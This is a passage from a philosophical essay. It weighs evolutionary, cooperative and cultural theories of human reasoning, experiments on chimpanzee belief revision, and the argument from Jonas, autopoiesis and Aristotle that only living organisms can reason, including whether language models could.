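The first two predictions fit how people answer a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking the first answer takes a few seconds, but most people who work alone don't do it, and instead find reasons to support that answer.

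### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Testing whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own requires equally good arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, therefore had people judge their own arguments without knowing it. They asked 237 Americans, recruited online, to answer five logic problems and explain each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their answers.

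For one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answers and arguments as another person's, and told participants they had given a different answer. This answer was correct if the participant had been wrong, and a common wrong answer if the participant had been right.

Afterwards 53% said they had noticed a switch, and the researchers excluded them. Of the remaining 108 people whose responses could be classified, 56% rejected their own argument. People rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't dismissing everything they thought a stranger had written.

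The share of right answers rose from 41% to 62%, but part of this rise came from the experiment's design. Participants who had first answered wrongly would now be right if they kept the answer they believed was theirs. If people had rejected arguments at the same overall rate regardless of quality, about 51% would have ended up right. People who had first answered correctly were also more likely to notice the switch, so the analysis left out a disproportionate number of the better reasoners.

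In a second experiment, 174 people gave quick, intuitive answers, then had to justify them and could change them. On the problem that the researchers later switched, 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it. They changed 17% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, a difference too small to show that justifying an answer helped them notice mistakes. But when those who missed the switch were shown their own arguments as if they were someone else's, they rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

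The participants earned 70 cents for about ten minutes' work, which might explain why they were lazy. But they became more critical a few minutes later for the same pay, so low pay can't explain the difference between the two stages. Their loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs probably explains part of that difference. The results still support the prediction that people judge opposing arguments more strictly than their own, because such loyalty is part of what Mercier and Sperber expected.

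Mercier and Sperber also expected listeners to recognise a good argument from someone they distrust, just as a mathematician can accept a scoundrel's proof. They report an experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources (Mercier and Sperber, 2019). The source did not seem to affect the ratings.

### Individuals and groups

In 1998, the American psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the selection task to students working alone and to groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. When Mercier and colleagues later made a similar comparison, the figures were 20% and 63%.

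If each student had a 9% chance of solving the problem alone, a group of five would include at least one solver only about 38% of the time, and a group of six about 43%. These rates are too low to account for all the successful groups, so many must have found the answer through discussion, probably because members noticed problems with each other's suggestions.

Discussion does not always help. Mercier notes that people who already agree tend to pile up arguments for their shared opinion without examining them, and may become more extreme. Other ways of combining what people know can also help. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports that people who competed in auctions built around the selection task learned as much as people who worked on it in ordinary groups. The paper attributes this to pooled information and to feedback from gains and losses. Arguing is one good way to combine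 what people know, but its success on this task does not show that reasoning evolved for it. People also treat their own arguments differently from other people's, which is better evidence for the theory because it is harder to explain if reasoning evolved for solitary use.

### Correction and cooperation

Many psychologists, including Stanovich, think reasoning evolved mainly to improve an individual's own judgements, partly by correcting hasty intuitions. Mercier and Sperber object that reasoning more often defends an intuition than corrects it. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, 2020) raises a different difficulty by showing that, on the classic puzzles, greater cognitive capacity predicted getting the answer right intuitively more than it predicted correcting a wrong one. Psychologists had assumed that people with greater capacity do better on these puzzles because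 they are better at correcting their first answers.

These findings weaken the claim that reasoning is best at correction, but they don't show that correction is unimportant. Researchers choose puzzles like the bat and ball because the first answer is tempting and wrong, and nothing happens to participants who get them wrong. Someone deciding whether the ice on a lake will hold has a stronger reason to think again, and might survive because of it. In *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, Salvador Mascarenhas (2019) finds Mercier and Sperber too negative about existing theories of reasoning.

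A middle position is that reasoning evolved to improve people's beliefs but does so best in groups, where some members find arguments and others find the mistakes. Mercier and Sperber's theory already requires something similar, since it can explain why people argue for their own side only if people can also evaluate others' arguments with some accuracy. If listeners couldn't tell good reasons from bad ones at all, they would do better to ignore arguments, and speakers would then gain nothing by giving them.

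In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), the American psychologist Michael Tomasello traces human reasoning to cooperation rather than argument. On his account, early humans came to depend on partners to get food, so they had to form shared intentions, in which two people pursue a goal together and each understands the other's part. Partners who hunt together, for example, need to know what the other has seen and agree on what to do. He thinks people first gave reasons to partners who wanted the same result, and that individual reasoning was partly a conversation of this kind carried on in the head. Later, as groups grew, people developed common standards for what counted as a good reason.

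Tomasello's evidence includes a 2006 study in which he, Felix Warneken and Frances Chen had toddlers and young chimpanzees play games that needed an adult partner. When the adult stopped playing, every child tried at least once to get the adult to join in again, but the chimpanzees never did. This supports the view that humans are unusually motivated to act together. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a toddler who hands a toy back to the adult isn't giving a reason.

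The two theories differ about what made reasons useful. Mercier and Sperber emphasise the risk of being misled, while Tomasello emphasises the need to coordinate. Both probably mattered. Two hunters who want the same deer may still disagree about which way it went, and each may be honestly mistaken.

### Inherited or learned?

All these theories assume that natural selection shaped reasoning fairly directly. The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes this in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that genetic evolution made humans more tolerant of each other, more attentive to other people, and better at learning and remembering in general. In her view, children acquire many distinctively human ways of thinking from the people around them, much as they learn to read.

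Reading has many features that psychologists associate with inherited abilities. Skilled readers recognise words quickly and involuntarily. Part of the brain becomes specialised for written words, and an injury can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech intact. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can't have produced an ability specifically for reading. This is a serious problem for any argument that treats specialisation as evidence that a skill evolved, including the cassava root argument for an evolved ability to detect cheaters.

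Some evidence suggests that schooling changes how people reason. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all the bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white. He then said that a certain place was in the far north and asked what colour the bears there were. Many farmers with no schooling replied that they had never been there and couldn't say, while those with a little schooling usually answered "white". The unschooled farmers were reasoning sensibly when they declined to describe bears they had never seen, but they hadn't learned the practice of accepting a stranger's premises and working out what follows.

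People may not have to learn everyday reasoning in this way. Mercier describes an experiment in which three-year-olds heard two people disagree about where a dog had gone. One said it went this way because she had seen it go in this direction. The other gave a circular reason, saying it went this way because it went in this direction. The children tended to believe the person who gave a real reason. This suggests that some sensitivity to reasons develops without formal teaching, but three-year-olds can already talk and have often heard adults give reasons, so they may have learned it from conversation.

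Heyes's view matters to the evolutionary claim because a learned skill has no simple biological purpose. People use reading for letters and tax returns, but neither is its biological purpose, because natural selection did not favour reading as such. If reasoning is similar, it suits human ends largely because people taught, copied and improved ways of thinking that they found useful. It might still have functions of a kind, since skills that work are more likely to last. But cultures also preserve habits that spread easily without doing anyone much good, so reasoning would suit human ends less reliably than a heart serves a body.

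Experiments on living people can't by themselves establish what reasoning evolved to do. They can show how reasoning works now, and if it is closely suited to a particular task, that is some evidence that selection shaped it for that task. But a lifetime of practice can produce the same fit. Most of the participants in the experiments on cards and logic problems were students or online workers in rich countries, who had spent years being asked to justify their answers. An ability that appeared early in childhood in every culture would be harder to explain by schooling, although it might still have begun as a by-product of some other trait. Evidence from other species also helps, because an ability that humans share with their closest relatives may be older than humanity.

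### What chimpanzees can do

In 2011, Mercier and Sperber wrote that there was no evidence of reasoning, in their sense, in any nonhuman animal. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) makes that claim harder to maintain. The researchers worked with chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They hid food in one of several identical containers and gave the animals clues of different strength, as Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* describes. Seeing the food was strong evidence, while hearing something rattle was weak.

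The chimpanzees chose a container after getting one clue, then got a second clue pointing to a different container and could choose again. They tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They behaved as if they were comparing the two clues, since always following the latest clue or always keeping the first choice would not have produced this pattern.

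*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes a harder test with 22 animals. A chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed that the apple was a picture stuck to a screen. In another version, the chimpanzee heard a rattle, and the experimenter took out a stone that could have caused it. Each discovery removed the reason for the first choice without giving direct evidence that the food was in the other place. The chimpanzees switched more often in these cases than when the experimenter revealed something that left that reason intact, such as a clear screen or a leaf that couldn't have made the noise.

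Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence explicitly and weigh it. Their co-author Jan Engelmann, in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, contrasts this with an amoeba, which follows chemical signals to food without reflecting on them. The chimpanzees' behaviour certainly goes well beyond that, but a chimpanzee that sees the stone might just realise that a stone made the noise, and so think the box is less likely to contain an apple. That would be intelligent, and arguably a simple kind of reasoning, but the chimpanzee wouldn't need to think "my evidence was bad". The experiments are better evidence that chimpanzees respond to the strength of reasons than that they think about reasons as reasons.

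It is unclear how well chimpanzees grasp logical certainty. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) report hiding food in one of two cups. When the chimpanzees had not seen which cup held the food, they were more willing to exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They also used information about the other cup to revise their choice. Jones and Call treat this as evidence that an animal can reason, without language, "it is here or there, it is not there, so it is here."

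A more demanding test uses four cups in two pairs, with a piece of food in each pair. If the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must contain food, so an animal that understands this should never switch to the other pair. An animal choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch about two-thirds of the time. According to *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, chimpanzees in an earlier study by Engelmann and colleagues switched 52% of the time, which is better than chance but far from perfect. When the experimenter showed that a cup had contained food, so that its partner must be empty, they correctly switched 85% of the time. In the later study, a mixed group of great apes switched 60% and 69% of the time in these two conditions, a small effect, and the chimpanzees in the group did not show the pattern. Engelmann and colleagues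 think that chimpanzees judge what is more likely without grasping that something must be so.

Other animals seem to struggle to judge which people are reliable, a task human adults can manage. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues let two-year-old children, dogs and pigs learn that one person reliably showed where a reward was, while another was right only half the time. When the two people later used a new signal, the children and animals did not trust the reliable person more, but became less willing to follow either. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that human adults do distinguish between sources. Since two-year-old children behaved much like the animals, this difference between humans and other species may depend on development and learning as well as inheritance.

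If the chimpanzee results hold up, the simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived more than six million years ago, could already compare evidence to some extent. That ancestor had no language, so the ability can't have first evolved for verbal argument. It more likely evolved because it helped animals find food and avoid danger. The need to persuade and coordinate could later have shaped what humans added to it. Mercier and Sperber's theory would then plausibly explain why people exchange reasons, but not why any animal weighs evidence at all.

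Human reasoning seems to differ most from that of other primates in how people respond to disagreement. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment in which Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues used lenses to make rewards look larger or smaller than they were. When a second view of the rewards contradicted the first, both chimpanzees and five-year-old children looked into the boxes again before choosing. When a partner who had seen inside the boxes chose differently, the children checked again, but the chimpanzees ignored the partner's choice.

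The studies in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* point to a smaller difference. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when a competitor had good evidence and they had none than when the situation was reversed, although the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak. Perhaps chimpanzees pay more attention to a rival for food than to a partner who is trying to show them something. Even so, a chimpanzee can only watch what its rival does, and can't ask for a reason or explain why the rival is wrong. Hanna Schleihauf, who led the work, told Scientific American that humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons."

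## The case that only a living thing can reason

Chimpanzees weigh clues about where to find food, and they need food to stay alive. In its biological form, the dependence claim makes needs like this one essential to reasoning. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that reasons has purposes of its own.
2. A thing has purposes of its own only if something is at stake for it, so that events can turn out well or badly for it.
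3. Only beings that maintain themselves and can die have anything at stake.
4. Therefore, only beings that maintain themselves and can die can reason.

Suppose someone finds a mushroom in the woods and wonders whether it is safe to eat. They check the gills and the base of the stem carefully, because a mistake could kill them. A phone app might identify the mushroom more reliably, but if the app is wrong, the person falls ill and the app is unharmed. A defender of the argument would say that the app's answer counts as a mistake only because people rely on it, so the app gives an answer without reasoning.

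The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Evolution does not appear in any of them. The first premise is plausible if reasoning is something one does to settle a question, and writers such as Jaeger and Tom Froese add that without needs, nothing would determine which of countless facts matter. The case for the third goes back mainly to the philosopher Hans Jonas.

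### Jonas on metabolism, need and freedom

Jonas was born in Germany in 1903 and wrote his doctorate under Martin Heidegger. He fled when the Nazis took power and later fought them in a Jewish brigade of the British Army. According to *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism*, he wrote to his wife from the front that freedom was the "guiding concept" for interpreting life. He developed the idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966).

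In *Why organisms are more than machines*, the physicist Adam Frank describes a chapter in which Jonas imagines a God who is a perfect physicist. This God knows the position and speed of every particle and can work out where each will go next. It sees particles gather into clumps, some of them stones and some animals, and drift apart again. Jonas thinks this God could not tell which clumps are alive. A stone lasts because its particles stay where they are, but an animal lasts only by replacing its particles, so no description of the particles at a single moment could reveal that it is alive.

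This argument seems too quick, because a God who followed the particles over time could notice that some patterns keep rebuilding themselves while their matter changes. Such a God would miss life only if being alive involves something that no description of moving particles includes. Jonas thinks it does, and that we know this because we are alive ourselves. Each of us knows from feeling hunger and fear what it is like for things to go well or badly.

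For Jonas, the most important features of life are freedom and need. An organism is free of its matter in the sense that it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it must keep getting new ones or it dies. A stone has neither the freedom nor the need. Jonas called the combination "needful freedom". He thought an organism has an interest in what happens to it because it can always fail to keep itself going.

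People's experience of their own purposes is good evidence that there are purposes in nature, since people are part of nature, but it is weaker evidence about which other things have them. Most of us easily recognise hunger in a dog, but critics think that anyone who ascribes concern to a bacterium is projecting human feelings onto chemistry. People also feel sorry for robots that fall over, so Jonas needs something other than sympathy to decide which resemblances to humans are evidence of purpose. Frank makes the simpler point that the only systems that indisputably display intelligence are alive. This is a reason to study life, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires life, since only living things could add in 1600 and machines can do it now.

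Jonas also criticised cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had used feedback to explain purposeful behaviour. A homing torpedo, for example, picks up the sound of a ship, detects that it is off course and corrects its steering. Jonas replied that the torpedo serves a purpose without having one. The sailors who fire it want to sink the ship, but the torpedo gains nothing by hitting its target and is destroyed in the explosion.

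Hans Jonas thought that sensing and moving do not amount to purpose, however closely feedback links them. A cat that sees a mouse will chase it only if the cat wants something, such as food or play. In his review, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explains that for Jonas a goal-seeking machine has only derived purposes, which do not feed back into its own constitution. A cat, by contrast, turns the mouse it eats into part of its own body.

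Jonas argued that a machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only as long as it stays active. Frozen human embryos are an exception. Some have grown into healthy children after about thirty years in liquid nitrogen, which effectively stops metabolism. A safer claim is that an organism has to keep rebuilding itself whenever it is active, while a machine such as a torpedo never does.

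### A bacterium and its sugar

Jonas had no detailed scientific account of how matter could organise itself into something with purposes. Weber and Varela (2002) argue in *Life after Kant* that the theory of autopoiesis provides one. They begin with Kant, who wrote in 1790 that an organism is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree's leaves, for example, feed the trunk, and the trunk supports the leaves. Kant thought that people have to understand organisms in terms of purposes but cannot find out whether the purposes are really there.

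Weber and Varela answer that the purposes are real. In their view, a system that produces its own parts and boundary, as a cell does, already has the purpose of keeping itself in existence, and everything it meets has a value for it in relation to that purpose.

Varela's example was a bacterium in sugary water, and the philosopher Evan Thompson developed it in *Mind in Life* (2007). *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (Thompson and Stapleton, 2008) describes the bacterium tumbling until it happens to face a direction in which its exposure to sugar increases, then swimming forward. *E. coli*, the best-studied case, does this by comparing the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium swims for longer before it tumbles again. On average, this takes it towards the sugar without a map or a plan.

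A sugar molecule is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it, such as a bacterium. Thompson and Stapleton use the term "sense-making" for an organism's behaviour towards things that are good or bad for it in this way. They see it as a relation between the organism and its surroundings, so nobody could find it by looking only inside the organism. Di Paolo, whom they quote, compares this to being a twin, which nobody could discover by inspecting a single baby.

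Self-production alone does not explain why more sugar is better than less. A starving cell and a well-fed cell are both still producing themselves, and the only standard so far is whether a cell does so. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself according to how well conditions suit its survival. An adaptive cell can respond to worsening conditions before they become fatal, so it can do better or worse while it is still alive.

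Di Paolo and his colleagues also emphasise that living systems are precarious. Each process in an organism would run down if the others stopped sustaining it, even if physical conditions otherwise stayed the same. Most parts of a dismantled cell soon break down, unlike the parts of a dismantled bicycle, which can lie in a shed for years.

A candle flame is precarious, because it melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if anything interrupts the process, so precariousness is not enough for having something at stake. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all display stable behaviour, and argue that stability is too weak a test of agency. Adaptivity helps explain how a living thing differs from a flame. A flame does nothing to find more wax when the candle burns low, whereas a bacterium swimming away from sugar soon changes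 direction.

Real bacteria do not always behave like the one in the example. In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can barely use, and that mutants unable to metabolise a sugar may still swim towards it. The bacteria respond to whatever activates their receptors, whether or not it feeds them. A defender of sense-making can accept this as a simple case of an organism going wrong by its own standards, because the bacterium is swimming towards something that will not help to keep it alive. But it has those receptors because they usually led its ancestors to food. So even if the bacterium's present organisation determines what is good for it, we need its history to explain why it usually swims the right way.

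### Weizenbaum's alien intelligence

Joseph Weizenbaum, a German-born computer scientist at MIT, reached a related conclusion without a theory of metabolism. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was troubled that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that an organism is defined by the problems it faces, and that human problems come from biological and emotional needs. People begin life helpless, depend on others, grow up and learn that they will die, and a computer does none of this. He concluded that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*).

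This conclusion is weaker than the dependence claim. An octopus also has problems very different from ours, and its intelligence may be alien to us, but it is still intelligent. Weizenbaum was willing to call a sufficiently complex computer system a kind of organism, and he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent it could become. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum's main conclusion was a moral one. He thought that computers should not do a judge's work even if they could, because nobody should have to accept a judgement about their life from something that does not share human concerns.

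Even the claim about alien intelligence has limits. Weizenbaum made an exception for some formal problems, and a proof about prime numbers is valid whoever or whatever produces it. A vet can work out why a horse is lame without sharing the horse's problems. Knowing what pain is probably helps the vet, but much of the diagnosis depends on X-rays and knowledge of hooves. So facing a problem oneself may be more important for judging how much it matters than for solving it.

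### Does the history have to be evolutionary?

People who think that reasoning depends on being an organism might mean that a reasoner must be a product of natural selection, or that it must be organised in a certain way now. Real organisms meet both conditions, so arguments about them often fail to distinguish the two.

In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, Deery argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence more than anything else, and that we should measure its intelligence by those needs. Evolution has not shaped artificial systems, so their developers would have to supply an equivalent of evolutionary history, either by representing it explicitly or by replicating it. Deery thinks it is unclear how they could do either with hand-written rules, deep learning or both. He concludes that nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything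 like the way animals are.

Bruiger (2018) goes further in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, arguing that having a body, in the sense that matters for minds, means having a history of relations with an environment, developed through natural selection. On this view, a robot with cameras and legs would not be embodied. He also distinguishes organisms from machines by their present organisation, saying that an organism's main product is itself, while a machine produces something else for its makers.

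The American philosopher Donald Davidson described a test case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Swampman is alive and has the same needs as anyone else, but has no ancestors.

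Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. He argued that it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and could not mean anything by "house", because it had never learned the word. This objection depends on Swampman's own past rather than its ancestry, so it would lose much of its force after a few years, when Swampman had met the friends many times and used the word about many houses. If reasoning required ancestors shaped by natural selection, Swampman could teach logic for thirty years without ever drawing a conclusion. I find it hard to see why anyone not already committed to the theory would accept this.

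Deery does not have to accept it. He could say that Swampman got by luck the same structure that evolution gave Davidson, and that engineers can't count on the same luck. Evolution would then matter because it is the only known way to produce such a structure. That is a reasonable position, but it turns the historical requirement into a practical one, and engineers might produce the structure by some other process.

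On Garson's account, training may be enough to give parts of a machine functions. In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates which small adjustments to a model's connections will reduce the error, whereas natural selection depends on blind variation. Training a model to solve problems is often closer to selection. The model produces many attempts, and training strengthens whatever made the successful ones more likely, which resembles Campbell's scheme.

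One objection is that engineers choose what counts as success for a trained model, whereas nobody chose survival as the test for animals. But selection for someone else's purposes can still produce an intelligent result. Shepherds have bred border collies for centuries to herd well, and the intelligence a collie uses to herd is still its own. A collie also gets hungry and tired, and has reasons to care about things no shepherd selected for. These are facts about what collies are like now, so if they explain why a collie can reason and a trained model can't, the argument no longer depends on evolutionary history.

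### From swimming to inference

The version that depends on present organisation has the advantage of allowing that Swampman could reason. But its defenders also have to explain what a bacterium lacks, since a bacterium maintains itself and can die but does not consider whether evidence supports a conclusion. This is consistent with the numbered argument, which makes being alive necessary for reasoning but not sufficient. Still, someone who thinks reason grows out of sense-making should be able to explain how it does.

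Jonas tried to trace a series of steps from plant life to human self-reflection. A plant takes in nutrients where it stands, but an animal often has to cross a distance to reach food. It therefore needs to perceive the food and keep wanting it until it gets there, which brings desire and fear. Sight lets an animal perceive a whole object from far away. Humans also make images, and an image can represent its object accurately or inaccurately, so people acquire a notion of truth and falsehood. Eventually they form images of themselves and wonder how to live.

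Di Paolo thinks Jonas has a firm argument only for the first step, that metabolism produces a standard because the organism has to keep its own processes going. Jonas then writes as though each new way of life introduces values of its own, but doesn't show that it does. Di Paolo asks whether the value animals place on sex or on their young ultimately comes from metabolism or from something else. He also objects that sight is less passive than Jonas supposed, since even looking at a still picture involves constant eye movements.

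The later literature has not closed this gap. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, name the transition from agency to cognition as one of the challenges for the theory that organisms are autonomous. López-Díaz and Gershenson try to be more exact about the earlier stages by separating four properties:

- Autonomy: a system regenerates the structures that keep its own processes going.
- Goal-directedness: it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
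- Agency: it also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what may happen.
- Open-endedness: it can change what it detects, what it can do and what counts as doing well.

People who took up farming had to attend to rainfall and seed in ways that foragers did not, and their idea of a good year changed. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent, and they do not treat the four properties as successive stages of evolution. Their distinctions help prevent the inference that a bacterium acts for reasons because it regulates itself. But even an agent that anticipates events need not weigh one piece of evidence against another, so inference requires something more.

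The main difficulty is that a bacterium's behavior is good or bad depending on whether it helps the bacterium stay alive, while an inference is good or bad depending on whether the premises support the conclusion. A patient who works out from test results that no treatment will help may be reasoning well, even though the conclusion won't help them survive. A relative who insists on hoping for the best may feel better but be reasoning badly. James made a similar point against Spencer. A theory of self-maintenance can explain why a creature would benefit from reasoning well, but it doesn't explain what reasoning well is.

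Thompson and Stapleton reply that abstract problem-solving depends on a broader kind of thinking that includes emotion. They cite evidence that brain areas once considered emotional also contribute to cognition, and vice versa. This is good evidence that people do not reason with a separate, emotionless part of the brain, but it does not show that every reasoner needs emotion. Similarly, the close connection between neurons and metabolism does not show that every reasoner needs a metabolism.

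*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes a more gradual route from bacteria to people. Its authors, Giovanni Pezzulo and Michael Levin, compare systems by their "cognitive light cone", roughly how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it, while a person can store sugar for a cake or try to stabilise world food prices for the coming century. On this account, there is no sharp boundary at which chemistry becomes intelligence. But Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as flexible problem-solving and apply the idea to machines as well as organisms, so the continuity between bacteria and people does not by itself support the claim that reason depends on a living organism.

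The example of food prices is also a problem for the third premise. Someone who works for an outcome a hundred years away will not live to benefit from it, but still has something at stake because they care how things turn out. Someone who could not die might still hate toothache and worry about a friend. Jonas suggested that value entered the universe through mortality. He may have been right, but it doesn't follow that everything with something at stake must be mortal. A defender of the premise could say that only a being with bodily needs can come to care about anything else. Caring may have developed that way in animals, but the defender would need to show that it must develop that way in anything that could care.

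### Would an artificial organism count?

In *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) discusses what he calls the biological objection, that machines cannot have minds like ours because they are not alive. He notes that Alan Turing did not consider it in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. The German philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs has recently defended the objection, arguing that feelings such as hunger and pain help an organism stay alive, that these feelings underlie all higher thought, and that no robot can be alive because no machine can be autopoietic, or able to produce and maintain itself.

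The last step is doubtful. Sunday Grève sees no obvious reason why a silicon robot could not meet the definition of autopoiesis, and notes that Maturana and Varela introduced the idea with the phrase "autopoietic machine". One could imagine a robot that gathers metal and sunlight, makes its own replacement parts and falls apart if it stops doing so. Sunday Grève also suspects much of the appeal of the biological objection comes from a bias in favour of our own kind, though he admits a biased belief may still be true.

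The definition also causes trouble when applied to people. According to Weber and Varela, a multicellular organism is not itself autopoietic in the way a cell is, and gets its autonomy through the organisation of its nervous system. If they are right, the dependence claim can't require the whole reasoner to be autopoietic, or it would exclude people. Thompson and Stapleton are less definite about multicellular organisms, but they think that cognition requires adaptive autonomy, and that nothing in principle rules out other ways of achieving it. Di Paolo suggests that organised bundles of habits can have an identity that they tend to preserve. He and his colleagues have living creatures in mind, but someone might build a machine with habits of this kind, and it is not clear why its habits would need a metabolism.

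Other work from 2026 also leaves room for artificial cases. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat intrinsic purpose as one indicator among several, and deny that it can by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism rather than on computation, but accepts that artificial consciousness might be possible.

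A simulation probably would not qualify. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of an autopoietic cell, with simulated particles that form a membrane and repair it. But the computer does not depend on that membrane. If someone pauses the program for a week, nothing decays, and the simulated cell resumes where it stopped. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is physical, but it doesn't qualify either, because it makes none of its own parts. Large language models are similar, because technicians maintain their data centres and replace broken chips, and the models do not rebuild themselves by answering questions.

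So if the argument is sound, it rules out reasoning in these systems but not in every possible machine, since engineers might one day make one that was alive. Such a machine would be consistent with the claim that reason depends on a living organism, because an artificial organism would still be an organism.

Suppose engineers install a theorem-proving language model in a self-maintaining robot, which has to find its own materials and will fall apart if it fails. The model still produces the same proofs. It would be odd if producing them became reasoning only because the robot could now die. A defender of the view that only living things can reason might answer that it becomes reasoning only if the proofs help the robot maintain itself, as its decisions about where to find metal would. But most proofs about prime numbers don't help keep a human mathematician alive either, and we don't doubt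 that the mathematician is reasoning.

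## The case that reason is part of a human way of living

Philosophers who follow Aristotle base a second version of the dependence claim on the human way of living rather than on metabolism. They argue that reason is the way a certain kind of animal lives, and that it shapes everything the animal does, including how it sees, what it wants and how it eats. If they are right, nobody could take human reason out of a human life and put it somewhere else, just as nobody could separate a horse's canter from the horse.

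Aristotle himself was less sure. He suspected that the intellect was the one part of the soul that could exist without a body.

### An intellect without an organ

Aristotle used "soul" to mean whatever makes a living body alive. Plants have a soul that lets them feed and reproduce, animals can also perceive, and humans can also think. In *De Anima* he compared the soul to an eye's power of sight. An eye that has lost this power is an eye in name only, and sight doesn't remain once the eye is gone. The comparison suggests that thinking can't exist without a body either.

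But in Book III, chapter 4, Aristotle argues that the intellect has no organ. A sense organ has physical qualities that limit what it can detect. A warm hand, for example, doesn't notice the warmth of water at its own temperature. The intellect can think about anything, so Aristotle inferred that it has no physical qualities. He added that a very loud noise leaves people unable to hear quiet ones for a while, whereas understanding something difficult makes simpler things easier to understand.

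In the next chapter, Aristotle distinguishes an intellect that receives ideas from one that makes things intelligible, as light makes colours visible. He calls the second separable from the body and immortal, but doesn't say whose it is. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote around 200 AD, identified it with God. Averroes, in the twelfth century, thought that the receptive intellect was also a single one, shared by all human beings.

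Neither of Aristotle's arguments is strong. A page printed in black and white can describe a red coat, so something with physical qualities can represent qualities it lacks. Hard thinking also tires people, much as a loud noise dulls their hearing. Aristotle himself wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, which ties human thought to the imagination and so to the body.

### Aquinas on images and angels

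Thomas Aquinas tried to reconcile these claims in the thirteenth century. He agreed that understanding is not the act of any bodily organ, but he thought the body supplies what the intellect understands, just as coloured surfaces supply what the eye sees. For example, a student trying to understand a theorem about all triangles will picture or draw a particular triangle. Aquinas also observed that illness or injury can stop people from thinking even about things they already know. He took this as evidence that people need mental images, which depend on the body, to use their knowledge as well as to acquire it. He also insisted, against Averroes, that the individual human being does the thinking.

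The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, draws on Aquinas's distinction between intellect and reason. Intellect is the direct grasp of a truth, and reason is the process of working towards one. Aquinas regarded them as two uses of the same power. He also used the distinction to separate humans from angels, who in his view have no bodies and don't need to reason because they see at once what follows from what they know.

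Aquinas thus comes close to accepting the dependence claim for reason in this narrow sense, and rejects it for understanding. He thought humans have to reason because they learn a little at a time and don't immediately see what follows. But a machine with incomplete information would have the same difficulty, so his explanation doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning requires a living body.

### Two pictures of a rational animal

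In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2012) distinguishes two views of how human reason relates to the capacities people share with other animals. On an additive theory, humans perceive and desire much as other animals do, and also have a separate capacity to monitor and regulate their perceptions and desires. On a transformative theory, reason changes what perceiving and desiring are in humans.

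In their introduction to a collection of essays on the philosopher John McDowell, Boyle and Mylonaki give Gareth Evans's account of perception as an example of an additive theory. Evans thought that an older system in the brain connects sensory input with behavior. He thought conscious perceptual experience arises when the same input also goes to a system for reasoning and applying concepts. This second system oversees the older one, which still works as it did before.

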